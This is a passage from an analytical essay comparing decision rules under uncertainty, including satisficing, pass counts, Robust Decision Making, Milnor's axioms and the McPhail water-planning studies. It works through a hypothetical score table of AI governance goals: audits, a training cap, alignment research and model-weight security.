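Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make a related recommendation, without using the phrase, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models mostly drafted under human direction. They advise continuing to invest in innovation whatever people believe about timelines, and suggest that preparing for harder scenarios often produces tools that are useful in easier ones. Both claims are plausible, but neither shows that this spending is the best use of the money in every scenario. Public alignment research helps in all four cells of the running table, but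 a government that chose it in short/hard would give up the 55 extra points that the cap would have brought.

The weaker meaning is enough when a measure is cheap and doesn't interfere with other goals. If a government can protect model weights with money and staff that it would not otherwise use, it can still choose between audits, the cap and research on their merits. But when goals compete for the same budget, officials or few weeks of parliamentary time, choosing one leaves less for the others, even if it does some good in every scenario. Anyone who calls such a goal "no-regret" should say what it would displace.

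## Counting the cells in which a goal is good enough (satisficing)

In satisficing, an analyst checks only whether a goal is good enough, without comparing it with the best available goal. The idea comes from the American social scientist Herbert Simon, who studied how people choose when they cannot work out every consequence. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1955) defined an aspiration level as the boundary between results that a person considers satisfactory and those she doesn't. As Mogensen and Thorstad describe it, she looks at her options one at a time and takes the first that meets all her aspirations, without checking whether a later one is better.

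The order of the search can decide the result. Suppose a ministry wants a goal that scores at least 50 in two of the four cells. If officials look at the cap first, they adopt it and never learn that audits reach 50 in three cells. Stopping at the first good enough goal is a reasonable way to save effort when each option takes months to study. An analyst with a finished score table has already done that work, so she can compare all the goals at once.

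She sets a satisficing threshold, the lowest score that counts as good enough in a cell. A goal's pass count is the number of cells in which it meets the threshold, and the goal with the highest count wins. At a threshold of 50, audits pass in three cells, the cap in the two hard cells, research in the two long ones and security in none. At 35, security is the only goal that passes in all four. At 70, research passes in two cells and no other goal passes in any.

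| Threshold | Audits | Cap | Research | Security | Highest pass count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | All four |
| 6–10 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | Audits, cap, security |
| 11–20 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | Cap, security |
| 21–35 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | Security |
| 36–40 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | Audits, research, security |
| 41–55 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | Audits |
| 56–60 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | Audits, cap, research |
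| 61–65 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | Research |
| 66–80 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | Research |
| 81–95 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Research |

Three people who agree on all sixteen scores can therefore choose three different goals if they disagree about what is good enough. The cap, which won under minimax regret, doesn't win outright at any threshold.

### Requiring a pass in every cell

An analyst can also apply a stricter rule and accept only goals that pass in every scenario. With a threshold of 35, only security qualifies, and at 20 both security and the cap do. At 50 no goal qualifies, so she has to lower the threshold or use another rule. Maximising the pass count always gives her an answer, although it may be a tie.

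Requiring a pass in every cell is closely related to maximin, because a goal passes everywhere exactly when its lowest score meets the threshold. The highest threshold that at least one goal can meet in every cell is therefore the highest of the four goals' lowest scores. In the running table that is 35, and the goal that meets it is security, the maximin choice.

If she instead maximises the pass count and keeps raising the threshold, she ends at the opposite extreme and picks research, the maximax choice. Research has the highest score in the table, so it is the last goal to pass in any scenario. The threshold therefore also determines how cautious the rule is, much like the optimism weight in Hurwicz's rule.

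Some supporters of satisficing choose the option whose result stays satisfactory under the most uncertainty, instead of counting cells or passes. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (2011) recommends this approach, called "robust satisficing", where people can't meaningfully state probabilities. *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010) notes that operations researchers had proposed maximising the range of satisfactory outcomes in 1972. Sniedovich saw a resemblance between info-gap decision theory and maximin, but a pass count doesn't share it because it accepts a few failures.

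### What a pass count leaves out

Audits win at a threshold of 50 despite scoring 10 in short/hard. They would still win if they scored −10,000 there, because a failure of any size lowers the count of passes by one. Someone who compares scenarios because they fear a disaster has good reason to find this unacceptable.

By contrast, small differences at the threshold matter a great deal. If audits scored 49 in long/hard instead of 55, they would pass in two cells and tie with the cap and research. That six-point difference is well within the error of any real attempt to score a policy goal.

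Pass counts can also tie a goal with one that is worse in every cell. The weaker version of audits from the discussion of decoys, scoring 50, 5, 60 and 50, passes in three cells, just like the original. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that a high enough degree of robust satisfactoriness could be necessary for a good choice but not sufficient, so a person may then drop any option that another one beats. The philosopher Michael Slote went further and argued that good enough can be sufficient, though the case for counting passes doesn't depend on this. On his view, it can be rational to sell a house for a large sum even when the seller could get more with no extra effort and would prefer to.

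The count also depends on how the analyst divides the futures. Suppose she splits short/hard into slow, medium and fast takeoff and keeps the same scores. The table now has six columns, three of them copies of short/hard. At a threshold of 50, the cap passes in four columns and audits pass in three, so the cap wins. If she also split short/easy the same way, audits would win by five passes to four. Minimax regret, like maximin, would give the same result under all three divisions, because copying a column doesn't change any goal's largest regret.

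### Why counting passes is a form of averaging

The division into cells matters because counting passes gives every cell equal weight. If scores at or above the threshold become 1, lower scores become 0, and each of the n cells has a weight of 1/n, then each pass adds 1/n to a goal's expected value and each failure adds nothing. The expected value is therefore the pass count divided by n. Dividing every count by the same number doesn't change their order, so counting passes and calculating this expected value always rank goals the same way.

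At a threshold of 50, audits get 0.75, the cap and research get 0.5 each, and security gets 0. Counting passes therefore has the same weakness as equal-weighted expected value, because the result depends on how the analyst divides the grid into cells.

Mogensen and Thorstad credit this equivalence to Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta, operations researchers who proposed a measure of robustness in 1972. Their measure differs slightly from a count of passes. A planner's first decision, such as where to build the first of several factories, rules out some long-term plans, and they measured the decision's robustness by the share of all acceptable long-term outcomes that it keeps within reach. They noted that this gives the same choice as equal-weighted expected value if every acceptable outcome is worth 1 and every other outcome 0. Anyone who counts passes is using equal weights, though whether those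 weights amount to a hidden claim about probability is a separate dispute.

The proof also shows that counting ignores how far a score exceeds the threshold. Research has the highest equal-weighted expected value before the scores are converted to ones and zeros. It loses to audits afterwards because its 95 in long/hard then counts the same as audits' 55.

### Robust Decision Making

Robust Decision Making (RDM), which RAND developed around the turn of the millennium, is the best-known method that uses satisficing for long-term policy. Traditional scenario planners often work with two or three futures. Analysts using RDM simulate hundreds or thousands and look for the conditions that make each strategy fail. Mogensen and Thorstad explain the steps through Robalino and Lempert's study of carbon taxes and technology subsidies:

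1. The analysts build a model of the system. Robalino and Lempert simulated a varied population whose decisions about energy affected the economy and government policy, which then affected later decisions.
2. They list candidate strategies. Here these were taxes alone, subsidies alone, and both together.
3. They generate futures. Robalino and Lempert gave each uncertain quantity a plausible range and used a search algorithm to find 1,611 combinations that could stand in for the far larger number possible. They then varied the five quantities that mattered most to the choice and held the rest at their averages.
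4. They run every strategy in every future and record how well it does, in this case by its regret.
5. They search the results for patterns. The combined policy could do better than taxes alone if people had different preferences, and if energy technologies either became more economical at scale or were ones people could learn about by adopting them.
6. They look for counterexamples in the futures they had left out, revise the strategies or the set of futures, and repeat the analysis.

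The search for patterns in the fifth step shows a decision-maker where a goal fails, which a pass count such as three out of four does not. In the running table the pattern is easy to see, since audits fall below 50 only when timelines are short and alignment is hard. With thousands of futures and dozens of uncertain quantities, nobody could find such a pattern by eye.

Once the analysts know where a strategy fails, they can try to repair it. One repair for audits is the half-and-half mixture with the cap, which scores 40, 35, 50 and 60. This raises the score in short/hard from 10 to 35 but lowers the number of cells scoring at least 50 from three to two. An analyst looking only at the count would reject a change that removes most of the damage in the worst cell. A better repair might start with audits and switch to a cap if warning signs appear.

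Lempert, Popper and Bankes, who developed RDM, define a robust strategy as one with small regret over a wide range of plausible futures, judged by different measures of value. They let analysts measure regret in points or as a fraction of the best achievable result. Mogensen and Thorstad found no account of how small the regret must be, and assume that the method's users must set the threshold themselves.

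This omission matters less if RDM is mainly a way of exploring a problem. Its developers have written that it reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for decision-makers to consider, and that it doesn't determine the best strategy. But they have also recommended robustness and satisficing as criteria for choosing under deep uncertainty. Anyone who takes that advice needs a threshold, and the running table shows how much the result can depend on it.

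There is also little evidence about whether the method leads to better long-term decisions. Its developers said this needs empirical testing. According to Mogensen and Thorstad, existing studies look at how decision-makers use and perceive the tools. Policies meant to work over many decades haven't had time to succeed or fail.

### Attempts to apply it to AI

People have been proposing RDM for AI governance for some time without carrying it out. Early forum posts outlined simulations in which AI developers, governments and users would each follow their own rules and react to one another, but did not include a working model.

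*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies*, by Isaak Mengesha, brought the idea into the research literature in March 2026. It contains no simulations and compares no strategies. It proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for them. Each plan would state what would trigger action, what the organisation would do and what resources it had set aside. The authority would then look for gaps and conflicts between the plans.

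Such a registry could reveal that two organisations each expect the other to shut down a dangerous system, but it would not show which policy goal performs acceptably in the most futures, because nobody would be rating the goals.

*Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is closer to RDM proper. It proposes open-source software or a consultancy that would generate tens of thousands of scenarios and let think tanks test their plans against them. The post compares this to preparing for a game of Othello. A player could test a simple strategy on billions of games, find the positions where it starts to lose, and watch for those positions during play. If she instead prepared by predicting her opponent's most likely moves, one unexpected move would make the preparation useless.

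Its author knew of nobody doing this for AI governance. The post also warns that if several think tanks adapt the same model, they may all miss the same possibility, whereas think tanks that plan separately tend to make different mistakes.

The closest thing to an application so far is *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, published in August by Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), who used RDM's principles without its simulations. They asked which abilities a government should have ready for an AI crisis, such as cutting off a system's computing power or coordinating a response with allies. Their scenarios covered loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. Within each class, they chose scenarios that differed as much as possible along three yes-or-no dimensions, rather than the most likely ones.

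The team planned to rate 65 abilities in 28 scenarios but had time to rate only 13, each at most twice, using their own judgement. They recorded whether each ability was relevant, usable without special preparation and irreplaceable, and rated its effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales. They calculated the share of scenarios in which an ability met a set of conditions, which is a pass count expressed as a fraction.

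One set of conditions, called "no-regret", requires an ability to be relevant, at least moderately effective and free of the most serious side effects. This is a third meaning of the phrase, since it compares the ability neither with the best alternative nor simply with doing nothing. Mobilising institutions and joint international action ranked highest under these conditions and stayed near the top under most of the others tested.

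They did not stay there when the team raised the threshold for effectiveness from moderate to changing the course of the crisis. Mobilising institutions then passed in only 4% of scenarios, and the ability to contain AI systems already in use came first with 32%. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if priorities really are stable across strategies, a government could act before it settles its attitude to risk. But the sets of conditions that gave similar rankings all required the same moderate effectiveness, and the one set that changed this threshold gave a different ranking. The stability is therefore less reassuring than it first appears.

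They acknowledge these limits and treat their rankings as tentative. They also acknowledge that leaving the scenarios unweighted is not neutral, because the choice of scenarios then determines how much each kind of event counts. They cite an American example in which 12 of 15 official planning scenarios involved terrorism, which skewed the list of government capabilities towards it. Their own library leans towards severe scenarios, because they chose the more severe when several fitted the same combination. A full RDM study of competing AI policy goals, with a working simulation and a stated threshold, does not seem to exist yet.

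### Why "good enough" and not "best"

An analyst could look for robustness by counting the cells in which a goal comes first instead of those in which it is good enough. In the running table, research would win because it comes first in both long cells, while audits and the cap come first in one cell each. This count needs no threshold, so it isn't obvious why satisficing is the better way to look for robustness.

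In *The satisficing vs optimizing debate*, Sniedovich points out that a satisficing problem can be restated as an optimisation problem. For Sniedovich, what matters is what a person optimises and what she only requires to be satisfactory. A person who maximises a pass count is still optimising the number of cells in which a goal is good enough.

Mogensen and Thorstad look for an answer in the theory of voting. They treat each set of probabilities that fits the evidence as a voter and each policy as a candidate. Plurality voting, in which each voter picks one favourite, corresponds to choosing the policy that comes first under the most sets of probabilities. Martin Starr proposed this rule in 1966, and RDM's developers cite it as an inspiration. Approval voting, in which each voter votes for every candidate she finds acceptable, corresponds to choosing the policy that is good enough under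 the most sets of probabilities.

Plurality voting is known to split support between similar options, which can let a less popular alternative win. In Mogensen and Thorstad's example, 60% of voters prefer a mixture of climate taxes and subsidies and 40% prefer taxes alone, so the mixture wins. If the ballot lists two mixtures with different levels of subsidy, the 60% may split evenly between them, and taxes alone win with 40%. Approval voting avoids this because most people who approve of one mixture would approve of the other.

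The same can happen with the running table if each cell is treated as a voter. Suppose the analyst replaces public alignment research with two separate options, university grants and a national laboratory, and grants do slightly better in long/easy while the laboratory does slightly better in long/hard. Grants, the laboratory, audits and the cap then tie with one first place each. At a fixed threshold of 50, audits still pass in three cells and each version of research passes in two.

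This matters more for policies than for politicians, because an analyst can divide almost any policy into as many versions as she likes. Mogensen and Thorstad conclude that satisficing with a fixed threshold is better than counting first places. Unlike minimax regret, it meets the requirement that a rejected option should not affect the choice among the rest.

Their argument works against counting first places, but it doesn't show that thresholds are needed. They say that another voting method without a threshold might be better than approval voting. One candidate is the Borda count, which gives a goal one point for each goal it beats in a cell and half a point for each tie. In the running table, research wins with 7.5 points to 7 for audits. But if the cap is removed from the list, audits win with 5 to 4.5. Removing a losing goal can therefore change the winner under the Borda count, which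 is the fault that approval voting was meant to cure.

Score voting is a stronger alternative. Each voter gives every candidate a number, and the candidate with the highest total wins. With the cells as voters, research wins with 220 points and audits come second with 190. Adding or removing another goal can't change either total. Score voting here is the same as equal-weighted expected value, so the voting argument gives no reason to prefer counting passes to adding up the scores.

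The better argument for counting passes may be that it is easier for the people filling in the table, who only need to judge whether a goal would be good enough in a cell, not whether it deserves 65 or 95. Mengesha and colleagues chose coarse ratings for much the same reason. With few raters, they preferred a reliable order to finer but noisy numbers. This advantage is real when most scores lie far from the threshold, but much smaller when they lie close to it, as the score of 55 for audits does.

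### Measuring "good enough" by regret

Lempert, Popper and Bankes use regret to define what is satisfactory because decision-makers want strategies that won't look foolish afterwards compared with what else they could have done. Mogensen and Thorstad think a serious drawback outweighs this benefit, because regret makes the threshold depend on which options are being considered.

Suppose a goal passes in a cell if its regret there is at most 25 points. Research wins with three passes, followed by audits and security with two each. Now add two options from the earlier discussion of regret, the voluntary code that scores 80 in short/easy and the long-term science programme that scores 130 in long/hard. Research now falls more than 25 points short of the best score in both cells, so it keeps only one pass. Audits keep both of theirs and win, although neither new option passes in more than one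 cell. With a fixed threshold of 50, audits win with or without the new options.

Setting the threshold as a percentage instead of in points can also change the result. If a goal must score within 25% of the best score in the cell to pass, research fails in short/easy, where its 20-point regret is a third of the best score. Research and audits then tie with two passes each, even if no one adds an option.

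Mogensen and Thorstad's second objection concerns catastrophes. If runaway warming made the planet uninhabitable and no policy could have prevented it, the regret would be zero, but people would still call the result a catastrophe. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore think a threshold for policies on climate, pandemics or AI should mark a level of harm that doesn't depend on the available options.

That seems right as an account of what "catastrophe" means, but it causes a problem when choosing between goals. A threshold of this kind has to apply to how well the world goes, not to how much a goal improves it. In the earlier example where the world goes 40 points worse in short/hard, the cap still scores highest there, but only 20, and no goal reaches 50 any more. The cap's pass count falls from two to one because the danger it addresses is greater, even though it still does 50 points better than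 audits in that cell.

With a fixed threshold, a cell doesn't affect the choice if every goal passes there or every goal fails. Regret avoids this, because some goal always has zero regret in each cell. Someone who expects short/hard to go badly under every policy, but still wants to limit the damage, has a good reason to use regret even though it depends on the list of goals. She could also keep the fixed threshold and lower it for that cell, if she can say why a worse result is acceptable there.

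### Who sets the threshold for AI risk

A threshold is easiest to justify when something important happens at it. A flood wall either holds the water back or it doesn't, so a few centimetres' difference in water level matters far more at the top of the wall than elsewhere. In a case like that, reducing scores to ones and zeros loses little information. An AI equivalent might be the point at which humans can no longer regain control of a system, but a score of 50 in the running table doesn't correspond to any such point.

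Nobody knows where such points lie, and disagreement about them is itself harmful. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* cites experiments modelled on climate negotiations, in which players had to contribute jointly to avoid a disaster. Cooperation collapsed when players were uncertain where the danger point was, even if they understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate. An agreed but somewhat arbitrary line might therefore protect people better than a long search for the true one.

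Governments already use such thresholds, though mostly to decide which risks to consider. According to Mengesha and colleagues, Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those judged less likely than once in 100,000 years. These limits keep the list of risks manageable, but the two-year limit alone could remove most of what people worry about in AI from the running table, and no later choice of threshold would bring it back.

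AI companies set their own thresholds, usually levels of capability that require stronger safeguards. Mengesha and colleagues report that these thresholds differ substantially between companies and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a system has crossed one. The companies know the most about their systems, but they also pay for the safeguards and gain from releasing products early. Anthropic now makes any slowdown depend partly on whether its rivals take comparable measures. This is understandable for a company that fears losing ground to less careful competitors, but it means that what counts as safe enough can change while the danger stays the same. Mogensen and Thorstad found the same fault in regret-based thresholds.

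Mengesha proposed an independent technical panel with rotating members for his registry, to make it harder for companies to capture the process. Such a panel could explain what a given score would mean in practice, for example how likely an audit regime would be to miss a dangerous system. Its members couldn't determine from their expertise how much of that danger the public should accept in return for cheaper medicines or faster growth. A legislature, or a minister who answers to one, has a better claim to decide that, because the people who bear the risk can vote them out.

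Whoever sets the threshold should do it before seeing the scores, because someone who has seen them can pick a number that makes a preferred goal win. In the running table, a minister who wants audits can choose any number between 41 and 55, and one who wants research can choose 65. The people involved may not need to agree on a single number. If they would all set the threshold somewhere between 45 and 55, audits win throughout that range. If some think 30 is good enough and others insist on 50, the first group should choose security and the second audits, so they have to argue about the threshold itself.

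## Why the rules disagree, and how often they do in practice

McPhail and colleagues explain the disagreement between rules by breaking each one into three steps. First, the analyst transforms the scores into regrets or into passes and fails, or leaves them as they are. Then she selects the worst cell for each goal, several cells, or all of them. Finally, if she has selected more than one cell per goal, she combines them into one number for that goal, usually by averaging.

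| Rule | Transform | Select | Combine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected value, equal weights | No change | All cells | Average |
| Maximin | No change | Each goal's worst cell | Nothing to combine |
| Minimax regret | Regrets | Each goal's worst cell | Nothing to combine |
| Pass count | Pass or fail | All cells | Average |

Expected value and the pass count differ only in how they transform the scores, and so do maximin and minimax regret. Other combinations of steps often reproduce a familiar rule. For example, averaging the regrets ranks the goals as averaging the scores does, because each goal's scores are subtracted from the same four best scores.

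McPhail and colleagues use the steps to advise on choosing a rule. A city's water supply has to meet demand, so a rule that marks each result as a pass or a fail is suitable. If the city worries about paying for plants it never needs, regret is a better choice. The more serious a failure would be, the more weight the analyst should put on extreme cells. This advice is harder to follow in AI governance because one goal can raise all of these concerns. Losing control of an AI system resembles running out of water, while holding back useful technology resembles paying for idle plants.

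They also rate how risk-averse each rule is, based mainly on which cells it selects, and give maximin and minimax regret the same top rating. They call the ratings subjective. A single scale of caution does seem to miss a lot, since security ranks first under maximin but ties for last under minimax regret.

Based on the three steps, two rules should usually rank a pair of options the same way if their steps are similar and one option is better in most cells. They should often disagree if their steps are very different and the better option varies from cell to cell. If only one of the two conditions for agreement holds, the rules could agree rarely or often, so that part of the prediction is almost impossible to refute.

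McPhail and colleagues add that if one option is better than another in every cell, all rules rank the two the same way. This is true of expected value, maximin and minimax regret, but a pass count can tie the two options. The claim also fails for rules that measure only the spread of an option's results, since adding ten points to every result leaves the spread unchanged.

No goal in the running table beats another in every cell, so the rules can rank the goals differently. The four rules form six pairs, and so do the four goals, so comparing each pair of rules on each pair of goals gives 36 comparisons. The two rules agree on the order of the two goals in only 13 of them, counting a tie under just one rule as a disagreement. Expected value with equal weights agrees with the pass count on four of the six pairs of goals and with maximin on none.

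### Three demands that no rule can meet together

Another way to compare the rules is to ask what a good rule should do when nobody knows anything about how likely the cells are. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, took this approach in a memorandum for RAND that became a book chapter in 1954. Most of his requirements, or axioms, are hard to dispute. The rule should rank the goals consistently, ignore what the goals and cells are called, and prefer a goal that is better in every cell. Three other axioms cause the trouble:

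- **Duplicating a cell.** Splitting a cell into two with identical scores should not change the ranking.
- **Adding a constant to a cell.** If a cell becomes better or worse by the same amount for every goal, the ranking should stay the same.
- **Adding an alternative.** Putting another goal on the list should not change the order of the goals already there.

*Decision Methods and Models* (Cordone, 2024), a set of university lecture notes, checks the standard rules against these demands. It doesn't cover the pass count, but the earlier examples show how that rule does. Splitting short/hard changed the pass count's winner from audits to the cap, and the cap lost a pass when every goal was made 40 points worse in that cell.

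| Rule | Duplicating a cell | Adding a constant to a cell | Adding an alternative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected value, equal weights | Fails | Meets | Meets |
| Maximin | Meets | Fails | Meets |
| Hurwicz's rule | Meets | Fails | Meets |
| Minimax regret | Meets | Meets | Fails |
| Pass count, fixed threshold | Fails | Fails | Meets |

No rule can meet all three demands along with the basic ones. Milnor also showed that dropping the demand about duplication leaves only equal weights, dropping the one about alternatives leaves only minimax regret, and dropping the one about constants leaves only maximin. The last two results need some further conditions, chiefly that an even mixture of two equally good goals is never worse than either. Without that condition, Hurwicz's rule also remains possible.

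Arguments about the rules are therefore largely about which demand to drop. Someone who thinks any division of the future into cells is arbitrary will want to keep the demand about duplication, while someone who expects disagreement over which policies to list has more reason to keep the demand about alternatives.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, proves a related result without using constants at all. With scores of 50 and 60, the proof goes like this:

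1. Goal A scores 60 and 50 in two cells, and goal B scores 50 and 60. Nobody has any idea which cell is likelier, so the goals tie.
2. An analyst splits the second cell in two. A now scores 60, 50 and 50, and B scores 50, 60 and 60. If duplicating a cell makes no difference, they still tie.
3. She adds goal C, which scores 60, 60 and 50. B and C have the same scores in a different order, so they tie as well.
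4. If A ties with B and B ties with C, then A ties with C. But C is never worse than A and is 10 points better in the middle cell.

Since C is clearly better than A, we must give up one of the assumptions. Gustafsson would give up the assumption that duplicating a cell makes no difference. He concludes that every plausible rule depends on how people divide up the possible futures, so this dependence is not a fault specific to equal weights.

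That conclusion weakens one of the main arguments for maximin, its immunity to the takeoff split. Plain maximin keeps that immunity only by accepting a tie between A and C, whose lowest scores are both 50. A defender can avoid the tie by first removing any goal that is never better than another and sometimes worse, then applying maximin. A would then be removed once C joined the list, although it had tied with B before. This breaks the demand about alternatives, but the violation seems minor, because C gives a good reason not to choose A. Gustafsson therefore seems to go too far in ruling out every plausible rule that is immune to duplication.

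He also considers treating two cells as distinct only if some possible option would have different outcomes in them. By that test, slow and fast takeoff are separate cells if someone can think of a policy that works better in one of them. He admits this would probably greatly increase the number of cells.

In *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, Puppe and Schlag (2006) found that Milnor's axioms single out maximin only if the ranges of possible scores in different cells overlap. For example, suppose every possible score in a bad cell is 0 or 1, and every possible score in a good cell is 10, 20 or 25. One option scores 0 and 20, and another scores 1 and 10. Maximin favours the second option, which gains one point in the bad cell and loses ten in the good one. But a rule that ignored the bad cell and chose the first option would also satisfy all of Milnor's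 axioms for maximin.

This matters for anyone who scores how well the world goes and thinks that any outcome in short/hard would be worse than any outcome elsewhere. She may want to use maximin because she fears that cell, but the axioms equally allow her to consider only that cell or to ignore it. She needs a separate argument for focusing on it, such as Gardiner's conditions for precaution.

Expected value with stated probabilities meets all three demands, as long as the probabilities of a split cell's parts add up to the cell's original probability. This is consistent with Milnor's result, because his axioms also require the rule to treat all cells alike. Cordone makes the same qualification when he says that no rule can meet every demand "without additional information".

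### What the scores have to mean

The rules also differ in how much information they need from each score. Suppose the people who filled in the running table could rank the results but not tell how far apart they were. Research's 80 and 95 could then be replaced with 68 and 70, since these would still be the two highest scores in the table.

Research's equal-weight average would fall from 55 to 45.75, so audits would have the highest average, at 47.5. The largest regrets would become 50 for audits, 40 for the cap, 55 for research and 30 for security, so minimax regret would select security instead of the cap. Maximin would still select security, and audits would still meet a threshold of 50 in the most scenarios.

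Other relabellings have larger effects. If every score of 35 or more became a number between 90 and 96, in the same order, security would win on equal weights, although no set of probabilities could make it the outright winner with the original scores. Each of the four goals can win on equal weights under some relabelling that keeps the order intact.

A pass count requires the least information from the scores, only whether each result is good enough. Maximin requires a single ranking of all the cells. Expected value, minimax regret and Hurwicz's rule also require the sizes of the gaps between scores to be meaningful, so the 15 points between 80 and 95 must represent as much improvement as the 15 points between 5 and 20.

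Asking experts about gambles is one way to give the gaps between scores a meaning. If an expert is indifferent between getting a result for sure and a coin toss between the best and worst results in the table, that result's score should be halfway between theirs. Doing this for sixteen entries is slow, and it brings the expert's attitude to risk into the scores. But without some such method, an average of the scores has no clear meaning.

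Surveys often skip this step. Suppose experts rate each AI policy from 1 to 5 in every scenario, and their ratings match the scores in the running table. A score below 20 becomes a 1, a score from 20 to 39 becomes a 2, and so on up to a 5 for scores of 80 or more.

| Policy goal | Short/easy | Short/hard | Long/easy | Long/hard | Average | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
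| Audits of developers | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Cap on large training runs | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Public alignment research | 3 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.75 | 2 |

Only expected value still picks the same goal. Minimax regret now selects security instead of the cap. Under maximin, security and the cap tie because their lowest scores, 35 and 20, have both become 2. The pass count also produces a tie, whether the threshold is 3 or 4, because no rating corresponds to the old threshold of 50. Relabelling the scores doesn't change the choice under maximin or the pass count, but rounding them this coarsely does.

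The research average of 3.5 also depends on treating all the steps on the scale as equal. If the step between 1 and 2 were more than three times as large as the others, the cap would have the highest average. An expert who uses 1 for everything from useless to disastrous may well have a gap that large in mind. Averaging over many experts doesn't show how large the steps are.

An analyst with only 1-to-5 ratings can safely count passes if the raters knew beforehand what "good enough" meant. Mengesha and his team did roughly this when they rated government abilities for handling AI crises on three-point scales. An analyst who wants to calculate averages or regrets should try several plausible spacings between the five ratings and report whether the top-ranked goal changes.

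### How often the rules agree on real problems

It is easy to invent a table on which the rules disagree. In Cordone's example, which has four options and four scenarios, maximin, maximax, equal weights and minimax regret each select a different option. Such examples don't show how often the rules disagree when the numbers come from a model of a real problem.

McPhail and colleagues tested this on three cases. For Adelaide in Australia, they compared 72 plans for expanding the water supply, with measures such as desalination plants and rainwater tanks, across 125 scenarios. They scored each plan by the share of years in which supply met demand. For Lake Como in Italy, they compared 19 policies for releasing water under 28 climate projections, and scored flood protection and irrigation separately. For the Waas, an invented river modelled on a stretch of the Rhine delta, they compared 11 long-term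 flood plans across 3,000 scenarios, and scored damage and casualties.

For each case, agreement between two rules was calculated as the share of all possible pairs of options that both rules put in the same order. Two unrelated rankings without ties would agree on about half the pairs.

| Rules compared | Adelaide, supply | Como, flooding | Como, irrigation | Waas, damage | Waas, casualties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
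| Equal weights and minimax regret | 95% | 95% | 94% | 100% | 89% |
| Equal weights and maximin | 41% | 95% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Maximin and minimax regret | 46% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 89% |

The rules agree much more than in the running table, except for maximin in Adelaide, where ties explain much of the disagreement. Many plans didn't meet demand in any year of their worst scenario, so they all scored zero and maximin couldn't separate them, just as it tied all four goals when none of them helped in short/hard.

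McPhail and colleagues say the results confirm their prediction. The combining step mattered most. Rules that took an average or a single value generally agreed with each other but rarely agreed with a rule based on how sharply an option's results cluster. In Adelaide, the equal-weights rule agreed with that rule on only 9% of pairs.

Agreement between the rules also depended on the options. Another rule tested, "undesirable deviations", adds up how far an option falls below its own median result in the worse half of the scenarios. At Lake Como it agreed with minimax regret on 97% of pairs for flooding but only 6% for irrigation, although the policies and climate projections were the same. This is probably because warming reduces the snowmelt that fills the lake for summer irrigation, and the timing of that loss varies between projections, so it affects some release policies more than others.

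The rules will probably agree less about AI policy goals than they did in these cases, where each ranking used a single measure that left out cost. A plan that builds more desalination plants will probably supply water more reliably in almost any climate, so most rules will rank it above a smaller plan. A score in the running table, by contrast, includes a goal's drawbacks, so the delay that makes the cap valuable in short/hard counts against it in short/easy. The ranking of goals therefore changes from cell to cell, as does the ranking of strategies on the heat map of AI governance plans.

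Two rules can also agree on most pairs of plans and still choose different winners. Adelaide's 72 plans form 2,556 pairs, so even with 95% agreement, equal weights and minimax regret order about 128 pairs differently. If one of those pairs is at the top of the ranking, the city would build a different plan depending on the rule. The comparison included no satisficing rule, so it doesn't show how often a pass count would agree with the others.

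McPhail and colleagues report that earlier studies found both agreement and disagreement between the rules. Lempert and Collins compared maximising expected utility, a precautionary rule and regret-based Robust Decision Making in their study of the polluted lake, and all three gave similar results. They still thought some approaches might suit particular audiences or circumstances better.

Other researchers found that the rule mattered more. In 2015, Herman and colleagues compared two measures based on regret with two based on satisficing. They found that the choice of measure could significantly change which option ranked first, although the two regret measures tended to agree. Also in 2015, Drouet and colleagues compared three rules for choosing climate policies: maximin, expected utility, and a rule that maximises the lowest expected utility over a set of probabilities. They found that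 the choice of rule could greatly affect the trade-offs facing decision-makers.

Giuliani and Castelletti (2016) first built the Lake Como policies and used them to compare maximin, maximax, Hurwicz's rule, minimax regret and equal weights. They warned that a rule that doesn't match the decision-maker's preferences can make the system's performance look worse than it is. That warning is compatible with the high agreement in the table largely because of maximax, which agreed with the other four rules on between 49% and 84% of pairs at Lake Como, while those four agreed with each other on at least 84%. Choosing between a cautious rule and an optimistic one therefore mattered more there than choosing among the cautious rules.

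The choice of scenarios can matter less than the earlier examples suggest. *Towards a better understanding of scenarios and robustness for the long-term planning* (McPhail, 2020) tested three ways of selecting scenarios for a standard model of lake pollution. The robustness values changed considerably, but the rankings changed little. This is encouraging for analysts who compare many scenarios generated by a model, but less relevant to a table with four cells, where removing one cell can change the maximin winner from security to audits.

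*How robust is a robust policy?* (Kwakkel, Eker and Pruyt, 2016) used five measures of robustness to design policies for making Europe's energy system more sustainable. Kwakkel and colleagues recommend using several measures, and found it especially informative to report a policy's average result separately from how much its results vary. This helps decision-makers see what they would be trading away, but they still have to choose a policy.

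A majority vote across the rules doesn't always settle the choice. Suppose option X scores 7, 17 and 2 in three cells, Y scores 10, 10 and 4, and Z scores 5, 15 and 3. Equal weights rank them X, Y, Z. Maximin ranks them Y, Z, X, and Hurwicz's rule with an optimism weight of 0.25 ranks them Z, X, Y. Two rules rank X above Y, two rank Y above Z, and two rank Z above X, so every option loses to another by two votes to one.

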